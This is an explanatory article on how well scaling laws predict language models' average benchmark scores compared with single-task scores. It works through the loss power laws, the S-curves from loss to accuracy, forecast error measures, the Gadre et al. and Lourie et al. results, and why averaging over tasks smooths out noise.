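# Predicting language models' average benchmark scores and single-task scores from scale

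## What is being predicted, and how a prediction is judged

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what text comes next. Large models cost far more to train than small ones, so developers train small models first and use the results to forecast how a large one will perform. The accuracy of these forecasts depends a good deal on what is being forecast. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, used small models to predict how often a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) would answer wrongly on 17 tests. Their forecast of the average error rate over the 17 tests missed by 0.05% of the true value. On HellaSwag, a single test in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a short scene, the forecast missed by 25.73%. With a different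 body of training text, the forecast missed by 0.14% for the average and 79.58% for HellaSwag.

The gap matters because people usually want to know whether a model can do a particular task, such as adding numbers or writing a program that runs, rather than its average score. A good forecast of the average may not be enough to predict that.

### Tasks, loss and compute

A *question* is one item with a right answer. A *task* is a set of questions of one kind that researchers score together, such as HellaSwag. The score is usually accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. The *chance level* is the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 25% when each question has four options. An *average score*, or aggregate, is the mean of a model's scores over many tasks. Each task normally counts equally, so a task with a hundred questions affects the average as much as one with ten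 thousand.

Developers also track *validation loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text that was absent from its training data. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, averaged over all tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 13.5%. *Task loss* is the same measure taken only on the correct answers of one task. On HellaSwag, it covers the words of the right continuation, given the scene that precedes them.

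Scale means the size of a training run, in parameters (N), training tokens (D) or compute (C), the number of arithmetic operations that the training takes. The three hang together through a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The 6.9-billion-parameter model above trained on 138 billion tokens, so its compute was about 5.7 × 10^21 operations.

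### The power law for loss

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and found that the loss fell along remarkably regular curves. With enough data, every doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Their formulas had no lower limit, although they noted that the trend had to level off somewhere, since nobody can predict natural language perfectly. Later researchers wrote the limit into the formula, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts, and the usual form is now:

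L(C) = E + λC^(−η)

L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of training removes because the text is partly unpredictable. The rest, λC^(−η), is the reducible loss, where λ sets its size and the exponent η sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that E is 1.8, the reducible loss of a small model is 1.0, and η is 0.15. Using 100 times as much compute then multiplies the reducible loss by 100^(−0.15), or about one half, so the total loss falls from 2.8 to 2.3. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the reducible loss is a straight line of slope −η, so extrapolation looks easy because one can fit the line to small models and extend it to a large one.

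Percentage error works well for judging predictions of loss. Gadre and colleagues predicted the validation loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters to within 0.7%, using experiments that took 300 times less compute. *Skaling* (2026) reports a mean error of about 0.6% on 112 high-compute runs after fitting only to runs that used less compute. The standard formula, which predicts loss from parameters and tokens, had roughly four times that error.

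These percentages make the forecast look a little better than it is, because they are shares of the whole loss, including the floor that no model gets below. In the invented example, 0.7% of a loss of 2.3 is 0.016, which is about 3% of the reducible part. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) also points out that there is no settled explanation of why loss follows a power law. The formula describes runs within some range and with some recipe, and changing the recipe can change the curve.

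Kaplan and colleagues recognized the gap between loss and ability from the start. They ended their paper by asking whether a lower loss would mean better results on the language tasks people care about. As a comparison, they noted that the smooth growth of an economy does not show which inventions are behind it.

Two years later, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) took up the same question in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, using examples from published results. OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model was correct 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, barely above chance, while the 280-billion-parameter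 model scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. They argued that any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, and that performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes smoothly.

The 2022 examples are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. They plot measured scores and do not test forecasts made in advance. The jump from 8% to 80% is also between two GPT-3 models that differ thirteenfold in size, with none in between, so the data cannot show how sudden it was. Still, the examples shaped the debate, and later researchers catalogued similar jumps ("breakthroughs" or "emergence") and tasks on which larger models score worse ("inverse scaling").

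### Two routes from scale to a score

A forecaster who wants an accuracy rather than a loss can go straight from compute to the score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did so at Apple with one curve per task:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy, and A and α are numbers fitted to the small models' scores on that task. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards 0 and Q rises towards 1. On multiple-choice tasks random guessing scores above 0, so Krajewski and colleagues first rescaled the accuracy, subtracting the chance level and dividing by the difference between a perfect score and the chance level. For example, a model with 50% accuracy on a four-option task has a rescaled accuracy of (50 − 25)/(100 − 25), or one third, so −log Q is about 1.10. If α were 0.2 (again an invented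 figure), ten times more compute would reduce −log Q to 0.69, which is a rescaled accuracy of one half, or 62.5% on the original scale.

The other route goes through a loss. One first predicts the loss at the larger scale with a power law, and then converts the loss into an accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to the small models. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used task loss for the first step and this formula for the second:

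Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here b is the accuracy of a model with very high loss, which should be near chance, and a is how far the curve rises above b. L₀ is the loss at which the curve is halfway up, and k is its steepness (negative, because accuracy falls as loss rises). The curve is S-shaped because weak models, which have high loss, guess and so stay flat at chance, while accuracy has to climb as loss falls further but cannot pass 100%.

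Errors in the predicted loss affect the predicted accuracy most on the steep part of the curve. If a curve rises from 25% to 100% accuracy with a steepness of 8, a loss forecast that is off by 0.02 shifts the predicted accuracy by 3 percentage points at the halfway point, but by almost nothing on the flat ends. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports this sensitivity in practice. Its S-curve fitted well, but small errors in the predicted loss were enough to spoil the predicted accuracy.

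Studies disagree on whether direct or two-step prediction is more accurate. Krajewski and colleagues tried both on their own models and found an average error of 1.5 points for the direct power law and 4.7 for the two-step version. They attribute the difference to errors in the loss forecast growing in the second step. Bhagia and colleagues found the reverse. Their two-step forecasts missed by about 4 points on average over eight tasks, while forecasts made in a single step from parameters and tokens to accuracy missed by more than 30.

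The two teams extrapolated over different distances, however. Krajewski and colleagues predicted results for training budgets at most 6.7 times larger than those they fitted, and they excluded from the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. Bhagia and colleagues predicted results for models that used about 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest small model, by the 6ND rule. A direct curve may predict well over a short jump from models that already show some ability, and badly over a long one. Both results are compatible with this explanation, but neither team tested it.

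### Judging a forecast

The simplest measure of a prediction's error is the difference in points between the predicted and actual values. The other common measure is *relative error*, which divides that difference by the actual value. Relative error depends on whether one counts right or wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 80% of a task right and the forecast was 75%. The miss is 5 points, and the relative error is 5/80, or about 6%. If we count wrong answers instead, the actual error rate is 20% and the forecast was 25%, so the relative error is 5/20, or 25%. Gadre and colleagues report relative errors on wrong answers, and Bhagia and colleagues on right ones. The contrast at the opening holds because both of its figures count wrong answers, but the 25.73% on HellaSwag cannot be compared with a relative error in accuracy from another paper.

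Judging a forecast also requires knowing how far it extrapolates. Predicting a model a hundred times larger than the last one is harder than predicting one twice its size, because any error in a fitted exponent adds up with each further factor of ten. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested this by predicting the success rate of the highest-compute model in a family from models trained with less and less compute. On the benchmark tested, forecasts were useful only when the largest model in the fit used at least about a hundredth of the target's compute.

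The distance a prediction extrapolates is different from the compute it saves, which papers often report. The sixteen small models of Bhagia and colleagues together used 3.2% of the compute of their 7-billion-parameter target, or about one-thirtieth, but the largest of them used only about one-eightieth.

A curve that fits small models closely does not necessarily predict large ones well, so fit and predictive power need separate measures, as *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) proposed. In the Apple results, a more flexible curve with an extra bend fit the small models more closely than the simple power law did, but its average error on the large ones was 2.0 points, compared with 1.5 for the power law.

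A small error can be uninformative, even when the forecast extrapolates far in scale. Suppose a task's accuracy is 50% for the small model and 52% for the large one. A forecast of "no change" uses no knowledge of scaling, yet it misses by only 2 points, a relative error under 4%. If accuracy instead rises from 30% to 70%, a forecast of 65% misses by 5 points, but "no change" would have missed by 40, so the forecast removes seven eighths of the naive error. Meteorologists call this share the *skill* of a forecast, and it is a better measure of whether a task is predictable than the size of the error.

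*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is one of the papers that compare their forecasts with a naive one, which always predicts a task's average accuracy over the training runs used for fitting. The naive forecast missed by only 2.4 points on SocialIQA, a task about everyday social situations, and by 3.9 on MMLU. An S-curve from loss to accuracy missed by 1.6 and 3.6 points, even though it used the true validation loss rather than a predicted one. Its error on MMLU was only about 8% smaller than the naive forecast's (a skill of 8%), though 3.6 points looks decent on its own. On HellaSwag the S-curve had a larger error, 4.0 points, but its skill was nearly 40% because the naive forecast missed by 6.6.

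The choice of baseline also matters, because a forecast of no change is easy to beat on any task whose scores have been rising steadily. For such a task, a fairer baseline is a forecast that repeats the last observed rise. Averages need the same scrutiny as single tasks. If half the tasks in an average rise by 4 points and the other half don't change, the average rises by 2, and a forecast of no change is again within 2 points.

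## Training experiments that predict an average score

Gadre and colleagues designed their experiment to address two gaps in earlier scaling laws. Those laws mostly covered models with a near-ideal balance of parameters and training text, but developers often *over-train* small models, giving them far more text than that balance calls for, because small models cost less to run. The laws also predicted loss, whereas developers compare models by their test scores. The researchers forecast average error as part of their attempt to predict test scores from loss.

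### From compute to loss to error

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models, with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, on three datasets: C4 (English web pages), RefinedWeb (also web pages) and RedPajama (a larger mixture that also includes code and books). To find good designs for small models, they first trained 435 candidates and chose four sizes (11, 79, 154 and 411 million parameters) whose losses followed the trend of the best runs. They then trained each size at ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. A ratio of about 20 gives close to the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Only nine of the 104 models have more than 411 million parameters, six with 1.4 billion and three with 6.9 billion.

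Their loss curve starts from a common formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

Earlier work had found α and β to be roughly equal, so Gadre and colleagues treated them as the same number. That lets one rewrite the formula in terms of compute, C, and the ratio of tokens to parameters, M = D/N. Since C = 6ND, it follows that N = √(C/6M) and D = √(CM/6), and substituting these gives

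L(C, M) = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η)

where η is half of α, and a and b absorb the constants. M appears only inside the bracket. Over-training should therefore shift the line on a logarithmic plot of reducible loss without changing its slope, and the small models did produce roughly parallel lines.

A second curve converts the loss into an average error rate, the share of wrong answers averaged over the tasks:

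Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate of a model with very high loss, and k and γ set how much and how fast the error falls as the loss falls. The curve resembles the lower half of the S-curve from loss to accuracy, in that it is flat for weak models and steepens as they improve. A forecast uses the first curve to predict loss from compute and M, then the second to predict error from that loss.

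With the published coefficients for RedPajama, the loss formula gives about 2.46 for a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. The predicted error rate is then 0.857 − 2.21·exp(−0.715 × 2.46), or about 48%. The same coefficients imply that the error rate would still be about 26% with the loss at its floor of 1.84, however much compute went into training. That limit is so far beyond the data that it deserves little trust, because the curve describes only scales near those of the models used to fit it.

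### The forecasts and their errors

The tests came from LLM-foundry, a collection of 46 tasks assembled by the company MosaicML. Gadre and colleagues kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. These include ARC-Easy (school science questions), LAMBADA (supplying the last word of a passage), several reading tests and five tasks from the BIG-bench collection. HellaSwag counts twice, once with no worked examples in the prompt and once with ten.

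For the 6.9-billion-parameter models, the forecast of the 17-task average missed by 0.05% on RedPajama, 0.14% on C4 and 2.94% on RefinedWeb. On an error rate of about 48%, a miss of 0.05% is roughly 0.02 points. By the same curves, a 1.4-billion-parameter model with the same ratio of tokens to parameters gets about 56% wrong, so a forecast of "no change" from that model would have been off by about 8 points.

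Still, no method could reliably predict the average on these tests to within 0.02 points. One of the 17 equally weighted tasks, BIG-bench's Novel Concepts, has only 32 questions. If the large model had answered one of them differently, the average would have moved by 0.18 points, more than seven times the prediction error. The 0.05% error therefore owes a good deal to luck. The errors of 2.94% on RefinedWeb, about 1.4 points, and 3.6% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens of RedPajama give a better idea of what to expect.

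Forecasts for single tasks were much less accurate. Gadre and colleagues reported forecasts for four tasks per training dataset, and repeated every forecast after dropping the 1.4-billion-parameter model from the fit. The table gives the relative errors in the predicted rate of wrong answers.

| Training text and fit | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | 17-task average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
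| C4, all six models | 28.96% | 15.01% | 16.80% | 79.58% | 0.14% |
| C4, without the 1.4B model | 0.92% | 2.04% | 96.16% | 61.79% | 0.42% |
| RedPajama, all six models | 5.21% | 14.39% | 8.44% | 25.73% | 0.05% |
| RedPajama, without the 1.4B model | 8.13% | 11.07% | 7.56% | 30.98% | 10.64% |
| RefinedWeb, all six models | 26.06% | 16.55% | 1.92% | 81.96% | 2.94% |
| RefinedWeb, without the 1.4B model | 15.39% | 6.26% | 6.79% | 6.52% | 15.79% |

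An 80% relative error on HellaSwag is very large. For a hypothetical model that got 30% of the questions wrong, the forecast would have been either 54% or 6%. Only three of the four single tasks are part of the 17-task average, which excludes OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. Four tasks out of 46 are also too few to show how large a typical single-task error would be. Gadre and colleagues did not claim otherwise, and left predicting individual tasks to future work.

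### How much depends on six models

Gadre and colleagues fitted the curve from loss to error, which has three adjustable numbers, to six models. Five were small: the four basic sizes trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the 11-million-parameter size trained again on 320. The sixth had 1.4 billion parameters and accounted for most of the compute used to train the six models.

Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the error on the RedPajama average rises from 0.05% to 10.64%, or about 5 points. Much of the increase is probably due to the longer extrapolation, since the target used about 24 times the compute of that model but about 280 times that of the next largest, which has 411 million parameters. The forecast was still better than assuming no change from the 411-million-parameter model, which would have missed by about 15 points. On C4, the error on the average stayed small, at 0.42%.

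In eight of the twelve single-task cases, dropping the largest model improved the forecast, even though it removed the best evidence about what happens at scale. On RefinedWeb, the HellaSwag error fell from 81.96% to 6.52%. On C4, the ARC-Easy error fell from 28.96% to 0.92%, while the OpenBookQA error rose from 16.80% to 96.16%. These swings mean that the fits were unstable, and that the errors in the table reflect the fitting method as much as the tasks. A likely cause is that the smallest models score close to chance on a task like HellaSwag, which leaves only two or three informative points to fit three parameters. Later experiments, with more small models and different curves, predicted HellaSwag scores much more accurately.

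The choice of small models also affects predictions of average scores. In an appendix, Gadre and colleagues drew many subsets from 29 RedPajama models and refitted the curves to each. Prediction errors tended to shrink as the subsets grew or included models trained with more compute, and forecasting test error took more compute than forecasting loss with the same accuracy. Their default set predicted better than the general trend for the compute it used. They take this as a sign that the set is useful, but it also means that a developer who picks other small models with the same compute should expect larger prediction errors. The default fit for test error took about 1,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, compared with 17,000 for the 6.9-billion-parameter run.

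Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks using only 154-million-parameter models. A developer could do the same before training anything large, so the selection does not depend on the results being forecast. But it restricts the finding to abilities that small models already show. The average excludes any test on which every small model scores no better than chance, even if that is the test a developer cares about.

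To find out how much the selection mattered, they varied the entry threshold for the 6.9-billion-parameter forecasts:

- With all 46 tasks in the average, the error stayed below 3%.
- With thresholds up to about 35 points above chance, it stayed below 10%.
- With thresholds of 40 points or more, which leave very few tasks, it rose sharply.

By their count, removing 40 of the 46 tasks still leaves a fairly stable error. The result for all 46 is less impressive than it looks, because scores stay roughly the same on tasks where models guess, so those tasks add almost nothing to the prediction error. The averages over fewer, easier tasks are better evidence because those scores do change.

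The forecasts also ranked models reasonably well. Gadre and colleagues compared the predicted and actual order of the nine models with 1.4 billion parameters or more on the 17-task average, and found a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Nine models are a small sample, but for a developer deciding which of several large runs to pay for, the correct order may matter more than a precise score.

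### Sorting the 46 tasks

The team released its scores on all 46 tasks, along with eight measurements of loss for each model, through mlfoundations, its public code repository. That allowed others to ask what the individual curves look like. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, plotted accuracy against validation loss for each task and sorted the plots into six categories:

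- *Predictable*: accuracy rises as loss improves, without much scatter around the trend.
- *Inverse*: accuracy falls as loss improves.
- *Nonmonotonic*: accuracy switches between rising and falling.
- *Noisy*: accuracy rises, but with a great deal of scatter.
- *Trendless*: accuracy is flat, or the scatter is too large to make out a trend.
- *Breakthrough*: accuracy starts flat, rises abruptly and then levels off.

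Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, came out as predictable.

Lourie and colleagues sorted the tasks by eye. The appendix to the published version defines the categories in words much like those above and gives no numerical cut-offs. They argue that a formal rule would have tied their conclusions to one formula, and that researchers who disagreed about a plot might also disagree about the rule. They fitted the exponential curve from the original study to every task and printed a measure of fit beside each plot, but did not use that measure to sort the tasks.

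This is a reasonable defence for the clear cases, such as a curve that plainly falls. It is weaker at the border between predictable and noisy, where the definitions differ only in how much scatter they allow. A stricter or more lenient reader could reclassify several tasks, and each task accounts for about 2 percentage points of the total. One of the 46 tasks, SocialIQA (SIQA), also had wrong answers marked as correct in the version of LLM-foundry that Gadre and colleagues used for at least some runs. Lourie and colleagues say they left it out of their analyses, but their published count still adds up to 46.

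A larger difficulty in comparing the 39% with the errors in the table above is that Lourie and colleagues looked at the shape of each task's curve across existing models. They did not fit the curve to small models and then check the forecast against a large one, so 39% is not the share of tasks that can be forecast successfully. A smooth curve can still yield a bad forecast if the fit is poor. HellaSwag may be an example. Lourie and colleagues found that models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama follow the same curve on it, as long as loss is measured on C4 text. That regularity suggests that the errors of 26% and 80% came more from the fitting than from erratic behaviour on the task. Conversely, a forecast for a breakthrough task might be accurate if the small models happened to include some from the steep part of the curve.

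### Which text to measure loss on

The choice of C4 as the validation text matters a great deal, because it can change which training data seems better. To compare models trained on different data, researchers measure their validation loss on the same held-out text. Lourie and colleagues compared two such texts, C4 and a collection of code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, the models trained on C4 and on RedPajama share one curve when the loss is measured on C4. When it is measured on code, the models trained on C4 seem far better at any given loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, RedPajama seems to be the better training text when loss is measured on C4, but C4 seems better when it is measured on code.

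An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model trained on C4 and another trained on RedPajama both answer 40% of the CoQA questions correctly. On C4 text, the C4 model has a loss of 2.8 and the RedPajama model has a loss of 3.0. The RedPajama model has reached the same score at a higher loss, so RedPajama seems to be the training text that gives more ability for the same loss. On code, the C4 model has a loss of 2.5 because it has seen hardly any, while the RedPajama model has seen plenty and has a loss of 1.5. The models and their scores are the same as before, but the C4 model now has the higher loss, so C4 seems to be the better training text.

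This reversal has a limited effect on the forecasts in the table, because Gadre and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each training text. They warned that comparing models with different training data by a single loss can mislead. They also found that the exponential curve described the average error whether they measured loss on C4, RedPajama or RefinedWeb. But programming languages are further from ordinary prose than any of those three, and even the loss forecasts on code were often badly wrong for models trained on C4. The reversal is a real problem for a developer who chooses training data by comparing losses and assumes that a lower loss means a higher score.

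### The same task in another set of models

Lourie and colleagues then checked whether a task keeps its category when someone else trains the models. They used DataDecide, a family of models that Magnusson and colleagues released in 2025, and took 200 checkpoints (saved states of a model during training). These covered five sizes from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, five bodies of training text and eight points in training. Ten tasks appear in both projects, and three of them produced noticeably different curves:

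- MMLU rises in both sets of models, but with a different shape and a different amount of scatter.
- CommonsenseQA rises and falls in the models of Gadre and colleagues, but follows a clean curve in DataDecide.
- BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, shows no trend in DataDecide, but does show one in the models of Gadre and colleagues.

Some of these differences are weaker evidence against scaling laws than others. Lourie and colleagues explain the BoolQ result by saying that the DataDecide models span too narrow a range of losses for the trend to show. On CommonsenseQA, the two projects gave the models different tests. LLM-foundry offers fewer answer options than the software that Magnusson and colleagues used, which by itself changes the chance level, and the prompts and worked examples differ as well. A forecast for CommonsenseQA therefore holds only for one version of the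 test, given in one way, and a developer who copies a published curve without copying the procedure has little reason to rely on it.

### Tasks near chance

An obvious objection to the 39% figure is that most of these models were too small for most of these tests. Of the 104 models, 95 have at most 411 million parameters, and the tests include parts of the American law-school admission exam, MMLU and several sets of mathematical problems. On 29 of the 46 tasks, no model with 154 million parameters reached 10 points above chance. If nearly every model is guessing, the plot will be flat, and the lack of a trend will reflect the models more than the task. Gadre and colleagues had noticed this in their own plots, where ARC-Easy followed the exponential curve, the BIG-bench task on computer-science algorithms rose in a step, and MathQA hovered around chance.

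Some of the tests are also very small: two have 60 questions and two have 32. A model that guesses between two options on 60 questions will typically score 6 or 7 points away from 50%, so scores can vary considerably with no change in ability. This could explain some of the noisy and trendless plots, and perhaps a few of the gentler declines.

I think the reply explains a good part of the 61%, but it cannot explain all of it.

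CommonsenseQA passed the 10-point test, but its score still rises and falls in Gadre and colleagues' models. At most 16 of the 17 selected tasks can therefore be predictable, so at least two of the 18 predictable tasks must come from the 29 that failed the test. This makes a task's distance from chance at small scale only a rough guide to whether its curve will be regular.

The reply is also little help to a developer who has only small models to go on. A flat line at chance looks the same whether the task will start to improve at twice the scale, at a hundred times the scale or never. The 39% is a poor estimate of how many tasks improve smoothly over the whole range from tiny models to the largest ones, but a better description of results on 46 common tests for models of the size studied. Krajewski and colleagues, who worked with models of up to 17 billion parameters, dispute that test scores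 are inherently hard to predict.

The forecasts of the average came within 3% on all three bodies of text, even though the 17 tasks include CommonsenseQA and the step-like task on algorithms, which are hard to predict individually. The average is easier to predict because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

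## Why an average moves more smoothly than its parts

Three effects, each with limits, make an average easier to predict than the tasks in it. Prediction errors on different tasks can cancel, averaging reduces the random noise in scores, and tasks that improve suddenly, but at different scales, add up to a gradual rise.

### Noise in the scores

A model's score on a task depends partly on chance. The same training recipe with different random starting values gives a slightly different model, and another set of questions of the same kind would give a slightly different score. Suppose that this noise has a standard deviation of σ on every task, and that the noise on any two tasks has a correlation of ρ. The variance of an average over n tasks is then the sum of n variances (σ² each) and n(n − 1) covariances (ρσ² each), divided by n², which simplifies to

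Var(average) = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As the number of tasks grows, the second term in the bracket shrinks toward zero, but the first stays the same. If σ is 6 points and the noise is independent across tasks (ρ = 0), the noise in an average over 17 tasks is 1.5 points. If ρ is 0.2, it is 3.0 points, and adding more tasks can't reduce it below about 2.7.

Survey statisticians call the same relation Kish's design effect. Correlation multiplies the variance of an average by 1 + ρ(n − 1). *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies this factor to repeated measurements. For 17 tasks and a ρ of 0.2, the factor is 4.2, so averaging the 17 tasks reduces noise only about as much as averaging four independent ones.

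The choice of questions is one source of noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. If a model would get a share p of the whole pool right, its score on a test with m questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). At 50% accuracy, that is 5 points for 100 questions and 0.5 points for 10,000. The 17-task average of Gadre and colleagues includes Novel Concepts, which has 32 questions. At the same accuracy, its standard error is almost 9 points, which by itself adds about half a point of noise to the average.

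The formula assumes that questions are independent, but often they are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Tripling the standard error multiplies the variance by about nine, so DROP is about as precise as a test with 1,000 independent questions.

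Some of this error cancels when comparing two models on the same questions, because they tend to get the same ones wrong. Suppose two models both score about 50% on 100 questions, and their results on each question have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then 5 points, compared with 7.1 if they had answered different questions. This matters for scaling forecasts, which usually compare small and large models on one fixed test.

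Randomness in training also adds noise to scores. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their random starting values. The standard deviation of scores between runs was 2.15 points on COPA, a test of cause and effect with 100 questions, and 0.21 points on HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions. The standard errors from the choice of questions were about twice as large, at roughly 4.2 and 0.5 points.

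Other work disagrees about whether training noise or sampling noise is larger. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that training noise was about twice the sampling noise across repeated fine-tuning runs (further training of an existing model). *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process images, calls the choice of questions the dominant source, but its repeated runs only tested a single trained model three times, which cannot reveal training noise. A forecaster should probably measure both.

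Adding questions to a benchmark does little to reduce training noise. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores fluctuate between the last checkpoints of a training run. AutoBencher, a set of more than 30,000 questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles, was noisier than a sample of 300 questions from ARC-Easy.

Their measurements also directly test the variance formula. For a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, they divided the standard deviation of each score over the last 30 checkpoints by its mean. Across nine common tasks, this relative noise ranged from 0.4% for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, to 3.0% for OpenBookQA. The relative noise of the nine-task average was 0.6%. If the nine scores fluctuated independently and had similar means, the formula would give about 0.55%, so there is little sign of correlated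 noise. PIQA and HellaSwag were still steadier than the average, because an equally weighted average includes the noise of its noisiest tasks.

Not all of their figures fit this pattern. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they list a noise of 4.9% for an average over 19 knowledge tasks, but no single knowledge task in the same table exceeds 2.5%. An average cannot fluctuate more than its noisiest part, so the most likely explanation is a fault in the data, such as missing scores for some tasks at a few checkpoints.

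Across 30 tasks, Heineman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between the noise in the large model's score and the error of the forecast. Noise therefore accounts for about 43% of the variation in forecast error from task to task. Much of the rest presumably comes from forecasts that would be wrong even if every score were exact.

### Forecast errors that offset each other

Suppose that a forecaster predicts four tasks and misses by +8, −6, +5 and −9 points. The typical miss is 7 points, but if the forecaster averages the four predictions, the result is only half a point too low. In general, if the errors are e₁ to eₙ,

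|e₁ + … + eₙ| / n ≤ (|e₁| + … + |eₙ|) / n

The left side is the absolute error of the averaged forecast, and the right side is the average absolute error of the individual forecasts. Averaging therefore never makes the error larger than the individual forecasts' average, even if every curve is badly chosen. The two sides are equal only when no two errors have opposite signs.

This guarantee applies when one forecasts each task separately and then averages the forecasts. Gadre and colleagues, like most researchers, instead fitted one curve to the average score. The two methods give the same forecast if the curve is a straight line fitted by ordinary least squares and every task has scores from the same small models. The forecast is then a weighted sum of the small models' scores. The weights depend only on the sizes of those models, so one can average over tasks before or after applying the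 weights and get the same result.

The average of several S-curves is usually not an S-curve of the same form, which can matter a lot in forecasting. In an invented example, scores on tasks A and B both rise from 0% to 100% along equally steep S-curves, but A reaches 50% at 10^20 operations of training compute and B at 10^23. A forecaster has scores up to 10^22 operations and wants to predict the average at 10^24.

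| Compute | Task A | Task B | True average | One S-curve fitted to the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^19 | 12% | 0% | 6% | 7% |
| 10^20 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 24% |
| 10^21 | 88% | 2% | 45% | 46% |
| 10^22 | 98% | 12% | 55% | 55% |
| 10^24 (forecast) | 100% | 88% | 94% | 58% |

The single curve fits the known averages to within about a point but misses the target by 36 points, because the fit puts the curve's ceiling at the pause between the two rises. With noise-free scores, separate fits to A and B would be exact. Fixing the single curve's ceiling at 100% would give a much better prediction, about 87%, but that curve misses one of the known averages by 6 points, so choosing the curve that best fits the known averages would mean choosing the worse forecast.

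The curve that Gadre and colleagues used, ε − k·exp(−γL), is a partial exception. If every task had the same γ, the average of the task curves would have the same form, and for a given γ, least squares would give the same result whether we fitted the average directly or fitted each task and averaged the fits. If γ differs between tasks, the average is a mixture of exponentials, which a single exponential can only approximate.

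Heineman and colleagues show that averaging does not always help. They used the two-step method of Bhagia and colleagues to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model from models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer. The forecast for the 19-task knowledge average had a relative error of 0.8%. For the eleven individual knowledge tasks they list beside it, the errors ranged from 0.2% to 13.7%, with a mean of about 4.5%.

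For mathematics, however, the error was 46.0% on a six-task average, compared with 38.6% on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and 11.9% on Minerva MATH (harder problems). For code, it was 29.5% on a four-task average, compared with 23.6% on MBPP and 9.2% on HumanEval, the two individual code tasks listed. Either some unlisted tasks had even larger errors, or the curve fitted the averages badly.

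The errors did not cancel, probably because many of the tasks in these averages are similar. Most of the mathematics tasks are variants of GSM8K, and the four coding tasks are two versions each of MBPP and HumanEval. A forecast that is too low for one version will probably be too low for the other. The knowledge tasks are more varied, from trivia to reading comprehension, so their errors are more likely to differ in sign.

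### Errors that every task shares

The error in a task forecast is partly specific to that task and partly shared with other tasks. Averaging reduces only the task-specific part. In the earlier example with correlated noise, the shared part is the 2.7 points that remain no matter how many tasks the average includes.

In the two-step method, an error in the loss forecast is shared across tasks, because every curve from validation loss to accuracy uses the same predicted loss. For a task halfway up a steep S-curve, a loss forecast that is 0.02 too high can make the predicted accuracy 3 points too low. If all 17 tasks in an average are near that point, the predicted average is also 3 points too low. If half of them are on the flat ends of their curves, the predicted average is about 1.5 points too low, but only because accuracy on those tasks hardly changes with loss.

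A new training recipe can have the same effect. Suppose a developer fits curves to small models trained mostly on web text, then trains the large model on much more code. If every coding task scores 12 points above its forecast, and a third of the tasks involve coding, the average will be 4 points above its forecast. Adding more tasks in the same proportions would not reduce that error. Scores on different tasks also tend to rise and fall together from one model to another, which statisticians summarize as a general factor, so a model that is unexpectedly good at one task will often be unexpectedly good at others.

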